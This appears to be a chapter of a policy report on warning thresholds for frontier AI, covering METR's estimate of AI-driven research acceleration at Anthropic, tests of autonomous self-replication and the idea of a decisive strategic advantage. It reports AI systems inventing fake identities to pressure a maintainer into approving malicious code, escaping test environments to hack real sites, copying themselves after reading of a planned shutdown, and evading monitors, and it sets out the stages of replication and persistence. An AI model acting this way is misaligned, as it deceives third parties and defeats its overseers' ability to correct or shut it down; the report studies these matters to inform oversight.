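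In September, Anthropic published figures showing that the share of its research led by AI had risen from 1% in March to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

The share of work that AI leads is hard to convert into a speedup. If AI did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before on the other 74%, the whole job would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because people also use AI for the work they lead, or smaller, if the 26% was mostly experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand. The figure is more useful as a sign of how quickly people are handing over control, and it rose very fast, from 1% to 26%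 in five months.

### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

Outside evaluators usually get much less access than METR had that autumn. When METR (2026) assessed another Claude model, Mythos 5.1, before its release in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. The evaluators had ten working days to run a few tests of their own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget.

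The larger project became METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR studied records of unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

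The dates on which each model became available to most employees were among the most useful records. A model can speed up research from that day, even if the company releases it months later or never. The August risk report covered two models that Anthropic did not plan to release widely, and a chart of public releases would omit both.

Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

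### How to estimate an acceleration factor

The public part of this estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score for each model. The analyst plots the scores against time, chooses a break date, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it. The slope of each line is the number of points gained per month, and the *acceleration factor* is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

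Suppose a developer's best model scored 120 in March 2024, 139 in October 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The score rose by 19 points in the first 19 months and by 24 points in the next 12:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{24/12}{19/19} = \frac{2 \text{ points per month}}{1 \text{ point per month}} = 2$$

The result depends heavily on scores near the break. If the October 2025 model was really 3 points better than its score, the earlier slope rises to 22/19, or 1.16, and the later one falls to 21/12, or 1.75, so the factor drops from 2 to 1.5. Using many models reduces this problem but does not remove it, since frontier developers finish only a few important models a year.

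The index itself adds more uncertainty because its points have no natural unit. A benchmark gives the share of tasks a model solved, and the analyst has to convert that into a score by assuming how much harder some tasks are than others. If the assumed gaps between the hardest tasks are too wide, recent models gain too many points for solving them, and progress seems to speed up. METR's estimates vary a good deal with such choices:

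| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models, with a break in October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about difficulty. METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so a reader who saw only "1.5 to 2.8" would think the estimate more certain than it is.

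Bot Mutiny offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The second would not, because the threshold concerns what the models can do rather than how well they perform on popular tests.

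METR's baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's rule refers to the *fastest* earlier sustained rate. The evaluators acknowledged that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow during the baseline period. If the company had sustained a rate 20% faster at another time, a 1.9-fold acceleration over METR's baseline would be only about 1.6-fold under the rule. METR's result is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it reached the policy's threshold.

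Unreleased models strengthened the evidence for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz grants that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. That account no longer fits once the unreleased models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The data that best distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration are inside the company, which limits any outsider who wants to apply the same method.

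### How much of it was due to AI

The rule's other condition concerns what caused the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration under way in October. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

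The figure helps to explain how the company could say "not yet" in August and announce a crossing in November without contradicting itself. In August it compared research with AI to research without it. The rule compares current progress with past progress and requires only that AI be a plausible reason for the difference, so a company can meet it well before AI alone has doubled its speed. If progress runs at 2.0 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then makes progress 2.0/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be.

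Most of the acceleration METR measured came from people doing research with AI help, so a trigger that required full autonomy would have missed it. One researcher told the evaluators that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

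Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This matters because bottlenecks are the main reason to expect the feedback loop to fade. But outsiders have to take the claim largely on trust, since Anthropic redacted the details.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The evaluators kept the right to disclose where redactions affected their findings, and they published a table of the topics they could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the topics included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

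Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, defended the decision. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. He considered the details commercially sensitive and thought they could show other laboratories how to speed up. This argument has some merit for safety too, since publishing methods for faster research could accelerate the race. But a regulator could keep the methods confidential, so the argument only justifies withholding them from competitors.

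The evaluators were not fully independent of Anthropic either. The company could refuse individual requests, and partway through the investigation it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. These disclosures make the report more credible, but they also show that the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

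### The determination in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its original prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, three days before METR's access ended. At the start of November it filed an amended version that added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that this version also added text on AI safety. In its last amendment that month, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research.

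METR's "early warning threshold" and the threshold in the prospectus appear to be the same. Both come from Anthropic's policy on automated research, and both depend on whether progress has roughly doubled. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but credits colleagues with the investigation, called it the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. After reading their report alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. METR thought July's models might already have crossed it, but Anthropic did not declare it crossed until November.

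Anthropic based its determination on the models it expected to have rather than those it had already measured, probably because a sustained rate takes time to establish. One strong model could be a lucky jump, and the company would need several more to show that the faster pace had lasted. Anthropic had forecasts, some of which METR saw, so it could decide before those models were finished. The estimate in August was just below two and the trend was rising, so the company could expect its next models to take it past the threshold even if the existing ones had not.

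Applying the rule to a forecast was cautious, because it gives more warning than applying the rule to measured results. It is also harder for outsiders to check, since recalculating a slope takes only the scores, while reproducing a forecast requires the company's data and assumptions. Another developer could use an equally private forecast to argue that its acceleration was about to end and that it had not crossed any threshold.

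### Four months from July to November

The delay between the models of 15 July and the November determination was about four months. The start of November is 109 days after 15 July and the middle of the month 123. METR's review came 113 days after that date, and most of the interval was taken up by the investigation:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the date of the July models to the start of METR's access | 28 |
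| METR's access to Anthropic | 78 |
| From the end of access to publication | 7 |
| Total | 113 |

If progress was twice as fast as before, those four months contained about eight months of progress at the old pace. The delay could also have been longer, because the July date is the end of the period that the August report covered, and the company may have reached the threshold before then.

Most of the 78 days went to verification. Anthropic's staff already had an estimate close to two when they wrote the private version of the August report, so detection inside the company took weeks at most. During the rest of the time, outsiders examined the evidence and the company moved to commit itself in public. Evaluators working inside the company all year, with continuous access to data, could have shortened the process considerably, but a rival government could not count on getting the same access.

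The delay did no obvious harm this time, because METR and Anthropic agree that the July models were not very dangerous. A delay would matter more if the threshold were set at five or ten times the earlier pace. At ten times that pace, four months would bring more than three years' worth of progress.

### Do the scores measure research?

The main objection to the exercise is that benchmarks consist of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while much of research is deciding which question to ask and whether a surprising result is real. News coverage tended to omit this qualification. AP (2026), for instance, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and did not mention the type of task.

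Some figures from the August risk report suggest that the objection is serious. Mowshowitz compares an unreleased system, "Model 2", with earlier models. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress, but on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it the broad skills that the index measures. If so, a company could speed up its research with a specialised model while the index barely moved, and a trigger that relied on the index would go off late.

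The error can also go the other way. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores that came with Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with independent tests. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer tasks can distinguish one model from the next. Two weeks after its assessment, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

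### Can staff judge their own speed?

Asking researchers directly would avoid the problems with benchmarks but is unreliable, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed it was speeding them up. A follow-up reported by METR (2026) found weak evidence of a speed-up with newer tools. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

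Even an accurate report of speed can mislead readers about value. METR (2026) distinguished between the two in a survey of how people use AI. Someone who uses AI to produce ten extra charts in an afternoon has done those tasks much faster, but has gained little value if the charts weren't worth making by hand.

In October, Anthropic employees who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave the polls very little weight and estimated that the company's progress had sped up only about 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was similarly sceptical of an earlier Anthropic claim that AI had made staff four times more productive. Taken literally, the claim means that AI helps the company as much as if each technical employee could do four hours of work,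 including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The author thought that very unlikely.

Staff opinion is a poor basis for deciding whether or not a threshold has been reached. A February survey supported the claim that the risk was very low, and the speed-up reported in an October poll was six times METR's estimate. Interviews were more informative because researchers could describe which step had become faster and what still slowed them down.

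### Other things that grew

Anthropic also had more staff and computing power in 2026 than in 2024. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. But staff and computing power were already growing during the baseline period, so they could explain the acceleration only if they grew faster than before or became more effective.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview with far more computing power than usual. This counts against the explanation that the model's jump came from an unusually large training run and that progress would slow once computing power returned to its trend. Anthropic may still have used more computing power than usual in other ways, since companies also use chips for small experiments and for running AI agents. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter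 alone. Any of that used to run more agents on research should count towards the threshold, because it is part of how AI speeds up research, but any used for larger experiments designed by people should not.

A new technique can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to past data, including a steady line and one that bends upwards, and checking which best predicted results it had held back. Three of its four measures had accelerated, apparently because developers had learned to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This method doesn't require choosing a break date, but it can't identify a cause any better than METR's can. Anthropic's rule needs its second condition because a human discovery could meet a threshold based on pace alone just as an automated laboratory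 could.

These objections show that an outsider could not have told whether the factor was 1.5 or 2.5, a distinction that a rule with a threshold of 2 depends on. They don't show that the acceleration was an illusion. Nearly all the estimates are above 1, METR's team based its judgement on evidence beyond the benchmarks, and some informed observers had expected less. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

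### Better indicators

Other measures could show how far automation has gone without relying on a single index. One is the *capital share* of research spending, the part that goes to computing power and other equipment instead of people. This share should rise as AI replaces researchers, and spending is easier to audit than a capability score. But the share also rises when chips become more expensive or training runs get larger, so accountants would have to separate computing power used to run AI researchers from computing power used to train models.

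Another indicator is how researchers spend their time. If they stop writing code and spend most of the day choosing between experiments that AI has proposed, their role has shrunk to supervision. Time records would show that change before it appeared in a finished model's capabilities, and could also show whether the remaining researchers are slowing the research loop down or only approving it.

Counting *subversion incidents*, in which an AI system works around its instructions or its overseers, would show whether control was keeping up with automation. Bot Mutiny reported one such incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute's investigations found no evidence of harm outside the test.

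A company can count only the incidents it notices. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation at Anthropic in which AI systems had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only during a large review of past records, which it began after problems at OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR had not verified this. A low count could therefore mean that the AI systems were behaving well or that the monitor was missing incidents, and inspectors would have to test the monitor before they could interpret the number.

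Companies hold nearly all of this information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. It warned that outsiders might be unable to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It recommends collecting the indicators systematically and designing transparency rules that make companies share them. Many of Anthropic's indicators have already been collected, and the results are in the redacted parts of METR's report. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena those results.

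## The ability to replicate autonomously

Automated research, however fast, runs on machines that their owner can switch off. Autonomous replication would take that option away. Once some copies were running on machines that nobody had located, the danger would continue even if the developer deleted the original or a rival state destroyed the data centre. This is why unauthorised self-copying appears in the Beijing scientists' red lines and among the examples in the Global Call.

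The idea entered safety testing when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, grouped three abilities under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation": acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new obstacles. They pointed out that it may become much harder to limit what a system can do once it has all three. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model can normally withdraw the model or add a filter, but neither step affects a copy on somebody else's computer.

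### What a system has to be able to do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) divides the ability into four parts. The system must obtain computing power, or the money to rent it. It must also obtain the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. It must then get those weights running on the new machines. Finally, it must persist, keeping copies running for long periods even if somebody tries to remove them.

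A system needs both computing power and weights, obtained in either order, before it can run a copy of itself, and only a running copy can persist. Machines fail and their owners notice intruders, so to persist, each copy must be able to obtain more computing power and repeat the whole process.

A failure at any stage stops replication, so the overall ability rises more suddenly than the ability to complete each stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a system succeeds at each of the four stages half the time and that the stages are independent. It completes all four in about 6% of attempts. If its success rate at each stage rises to 95%, it completes all four in about 81% of attempts.

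How hard the weights are to obtain depends on the developer. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, so an AI agent can too. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, so a model would have to steal them to copy itself. An agent could also copy only its *scaffold*, the program of instructions and tools around the model, and pay for the model's answers through the company's usual service. Those copies are much easier to stop, because the company can close the account. Researchers have used "self-replication" for several of these things, which causes much of the disagreement over their results.

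### When copies multiply and when they die out

A population of copies grows only while each copy earns or takes more computing power than it uses. Even then it may shrink if people find and remove copies fast enough. A simple formula covers both conditions:

$$N_{\text{next month}} = N_{\text{this month}} \times g \times s$$

*N* is the number of copies, *g* is the number of copies that one copy's monthly income can keep running, and *s* is the share of copies that survive the month.

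The following numbers are invented. There are 100 copies, a machine for one copy costs $1,000 a month, and each copy brings in $1,500 a month, so *g* is 1.5. Together they can pay for 150 copies. If defenders find and remove 20% of those, 120 remain, and if they remove 40%, 90 remain.

| Illustrative number of copies | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
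| Defenders remove 20% a month | 100 | 173 | 299 | 892 | 7,950 |
| Defenders remove 40% a month | 100 | 73 | 53 | 28 | 8 |

The copies earn more than they spend in both rows, but their population shrinks if defenders remove more than 1 − 1/*g* of it each month, which here is one third. If each copy brought in $3,000, defenders would have to remove more than two thirds of the population every month to shrink it. If each brought in only $900, the population would shrink by a tenth a month even if nobody looked for the copies.

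In practice *g* would change over time. It would fall as the copies used up the easiest sources of money and the least secure machines, or as legitimate AI services did the same work more cheaply. It would rise as models became more capable or needed less computing power, so a population that would have died out with this year's model might grow with next year's.

An AI system that can take over other people's computers has less need to rent its own. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow that runs its AI model on the graphics processors of the computers it has infected. It uses the computing power of each newly infected computer to work out how to infect the next. Such a virus is limited by the supply of machines that are both powerful enough to run the model and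 poorly defended enough for the virus to take over.

### The first claims that AI had crossed the line

In early tests in 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks, but the researchers warned that such tests could not rule out the ability to replicate autonomously in the next generation of models.

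A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had already crossed the line. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they gave tools to two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, and told them to replicate. The Llama system produced a separate working copy in half of its trials and the Qwen system in nine out of ten. The team's second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. More capable models tended to do better, but even a small model with 14 billion parameters could do it. The researchers said they had followed the same protocol as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had both judged the risk from their own models to be minimal.

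The Fudan tests left out most of what would make replication hard. The models already had access to their own weights and somewhere to put the copy, so of the four parts, the experiments mainly tested running a copy. The job took roughly 30 steps, most of them things language models do well, such as writing code and operating a command line. Critics also pointed out that ordinary computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. Defenders cope with a virus partly because it cannot find another way in after they fix the flaw it depends on. An AI replicator that could find another way in would be a new kind of threat, but a model copying files between machines it was allowed to use is poor evidence of that ability.

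The announcement was premature if the red line means a system that could survive outside the laboratory. The studies do show that starting a copy was no longer the hard part by 2024, even for models that anyone can download. The second study also reported that a system sometimes copied itself without being explicitly told to, including after it read a message saying its operators would shut it down. This is some evidence about motive, which most replication tests don't measure, although the researchers had written the message for the system to find.

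AISI's test, RepliBench, covers the four parts but not the whole chain. Its 86 tasks run in a sealed environment that simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. AISI reasons that a model unable to do the parts probably cannot replicate, but that a model able to do all of them still might not manage the whole chain. In the first results, from 2025, five frontier models could rent computing power and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

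AISI found that by the third quarter of that year, the best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but still had trouble getting copies onto machines and keeping access to them. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) scored copying and persistence on separate scales and found that models had the same difficulty, partly because they lost track of what they had been doing. Persistence was therefore the weak point in two tests with quite different designs. Both sets of scores are more than a year old, though, and the models have changed a great deal since.

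### What the 2026 tests added

Newer tests put the system under more pressure or require it to complete every step of replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to create a complete working replica, including weights, code and the software environment, on other machines without supervision. In one of its scenarios, the agent has to keep a service running under changing demand, and copying itself helps it do so. In another, an automated process keeps removing the services the agent sets up. This second scenario comes closer to testing persistence than checking for a single successful copy does.

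In May, Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported what it considered the first case of an AI breaking into a computer and replicating end to end. According to Euronews (2026), it tested several versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus, as well as Alibaba's Qwen, on computers with deliberately planted security flaws. The new copies could continue the attack from the machines they had reached. Live in the Future reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, against roughly 6% for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. These figures match the four-stage illustration above, so the whole increase could be explained by the success rate at each stage rising from one in two to near-certainty.

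Claude had no access to its own weights in these trials, so instead of copying itself it installed a different, open-weight model and passed the job on to that model. Anthropic could have stopped the original at any time, and the successors would have been only as capable as the open model. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports other objections from outside experts: the researchers told the models to replicate, supplied the tools and pointed them at machines with many bugs. The success rate therefore measures competence against weak defences, not how often an attempt would succeed against a well-run company.

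Anthropic's own test in October asked whether a replicator could do without data centres altogether. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, looked at cheap household electronics such as television boxes and smart ovens. They report three main results:

- A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.
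- A model with 26 billion parameters ran across 15 Android television boxes, at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second.
- GLM-5.2, a much stronger open-weight model from China, spread to all 8 devices in a simulated network in 4 of 5 trials.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

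The television boxes cost about $55 each, or around $825 for the set. Together they produced only 0.39 tokens a second, which is about 34,000 a day. If taking over the next device needed 100,000 tokens (an invented figure), the set would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a doubling time of days.

Critics argued that these results did not justify the warning. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. His point about replication is strong. GLM-5.2 was too large for the simulated devices, so it directed the spread from a separate server, and switching off that server would have ended the outbreak. The simulated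 devices also accepted connections without a login. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman treat their success rate as an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). The objection about agency matters less for a trigger, because a person could tell a model to spread.

Saxton's own small trial illustrates the remaining obstacle, which is that models small enough to fit on cheap devices are still unreliable. A model with 1 billion parameters ran comfortably on a cheap home computer with 4 GB of memory and wrote faster than Saxton could read. It passed six of eight simple checks, but when Saxton asked it to control a light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. The next larger version did not fit in the spare memory. This obstacle shrinks as small models improve.

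In early 2026, METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI could start *rogue deployments*, agents running inside the company without its permission. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them robust against a company that was trying to shut them down. An agent could have a motive without wanting to survive because, as the podcaster Robert Wiblin explains, companies train models to pursue a solution very aggressively, and extra computing power helps with most problems. METR's result agrees with the older tests on persistence, and is more reassuring because the models are newer and the agents would start with far better access than an intruder has.

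### Ability, attempt and established population

A replication trigger could refer to any of three events: a system shows the ability to replicate in a test, it attempts to replicate outside a test, or an established population of copies survives on machines that nobody controls. The evidence so far concerns ability, which has the advantage that a developer can see it before releasing a model.

The ability to replicate autonomously is weak evidence that a model would try to, or that it would succeed if it did. AISI cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not establish either. The threshold is also hard to set. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy counted a 50% success rate on a list of tasks as an early sign of autonomous replication. If a score defines the ability, a developer that tests its model badly can conclude that the model lacks it.

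With a trigger based on ability, it is also hard to identify which project to stop. GLM-5.2 has already passed a simplified version of the test, and its weights are public, so stopping its developer now would not recall them. The ability is more useful as a trigger before an open release, when the company can still decide whether everyone gets the weights.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes agents that acquire resources, evade shutdown and, in Longterm Wiki's summary, potentially reach the equivalent of millions of human workers. Yet according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR decided not to give replication its own high-priority threshold and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. That seems right, because the danger from the copies depends on what the model can do. Copies of a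 weak model would be a nuisance much like existing malware, while copies able to do AI research would amount to a new frontier project with no owner.

An attempt to replicate outside a test would be much stronger evidence than a test score. Nobody has disclosed a confirmed case of a frontier model copying its weights out of its developer's control, but incidents in 2026 give some idea of how soon people would notice one. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was supposed to be highly isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, report that the models were apparently seeking information to help with their assigned task, and Nate Soares of MIRI called the incident "a warning shot".

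On 30 July Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions that its review of past records had found. It blamed a misconfigured test that led Claude to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic also stressed that Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape. But the review had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A developer with complete records had overlooked a break-in by its own model for more than six months, long enough for the population in the growing example above to triple.

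AISI caught its incident faster. Claude Mythos 5, the model that invented fake identities to get malicious code approved, acted over about three days before an alert on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, two of them by an OpenAI model. Staff were able to end every run within an hour of the alert because all the agents were still on AISI's machines and none had tried to break out of the test environment. If the agents had copied themselves elsewhere, ending the runs would have done little to stop those copies.

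In that incident, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. No model copied itself, but the activity continued after the run that began it had ended. A trigger based only on copied weights would not cover this kind of persistence.

The replication criterion could also be triggered by something other than an AI copying itself. SecurityWeek describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents with conflicting assignments on the same software came to see one another as saboteurs and released self-replicating malware against each other. Only the malware copied itself, not the model. Inspectors would have to establish whether a model or only its malware had spread before they could say that a replication line had been crossed.

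A definition of autonomous replication should leave out intention. In Fortune (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth objects that phrases such as "going rogue" make the problem of control harder, and the article adds that people who believe agents act of their own accord may lose sight of the humans responsible. AISI concluded that its agents had used deception to pursue the task it set them. An agent that copied itself to finish a task would be just as hard to remove as one that did so to survive, so what counts as an attempt to replicate should depend on what the system does.

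An established population of copies would prove that the danger was real, but it might be large before anybody recognised it. Owners of infected machines would see scattered problems, such as a slow device or an unexplained bill, and somebody would have to connect them. If the population doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month. If each copy needed 15 television boxes, those thousand would occupy 15,000 of them. An investigation as long as METR's 78 days at Anthropic would allow time for 26 doublings, although the copies would run out of suitable machines well before that.

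A shortage of machines is also the main reason to doubt that such a population would become powerful. The best chips sit in data centres whose owners watch them closely, and new chips go to paying customers. Rogue copies might persist for years on badly secured equipment without ever having the computing power of a single large company. But even a small population would be very hard to eliminate. METR thought authorities probably could not shut down well-hidden clusters, and Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on household devices has no central point to switch off. Anthropic's advice, in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), is to make devices harder to infect but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay". Once copies have spread, stopping the project that trained the model would not remove them, though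 it could keep them from getting a better model.

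## A decisive capability lead

A project that its owner fully controls can also become intolerable to other states if its lead grows too large for them to resist. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. He thought the first project to build a superintelligence might gain one, depending on how its lead compared with the time AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If thatRise took a few days, a project some months ahead would finish before its nearest rival had begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

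Later definitions differ in ways that matter for a trigger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, require that the holder of the advantage can secure the outcomes it wants across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, sets a military test, which a state passes if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A state with a decisive advantage could be almost certain of defeating any rival and still lose cities to warheads it failed to destroy. The advantage is overwhelming only if the state could use it with almost no losses.

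All these definitions compare rivals, so testing a single model cannot show whether its owner dominates anyone, although it can show whether the model is able to copy itself. Delaney points out that an American lead of one week would not bring supremacy at any level of ability. If China's systems stayed nearly as good as America's throughout, China would probably keep its power however capable both became.

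A rival can therefore remove the danger either by stopping the leader or by catching up. A comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay counts stealing a model as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But catching up increases the risks behind the other triggers, since each additional copy of a powerful model is one more that somebody could misuse or lose control of.

### From a research lead to military dominance

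In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an economic route and a military route to a decisive lead. If AI can do most work, a country's stock of chips largely determines how much it can produce, and a richer country can afford larger forces. The military route is to develop "superweapons". Hendrycks and Khoja give advanced missile defences, next-generation drones and highly destructive cyberweapons as examples, but they consider how quickly a state could field new weapons more important than any particular weapon.

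On each route, the leader has to turn better AI into better designs, build them in quantity, train forces to use them, and then defeat whatever its rivals have left to retaliate with. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, warns that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AI would have to do specific, valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes the attempt to turn AI into power might fail entirely.

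Even complete technological superiority does not guarantee political control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this point on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in an interview with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, which are a much greater obstacle.

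### Could superintelligence neutralise every nuclear weapon?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a *second strike* capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. While a state has this ability, a stronger rival must avoid threatening its survival. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength and still can't force it to do much against its will.

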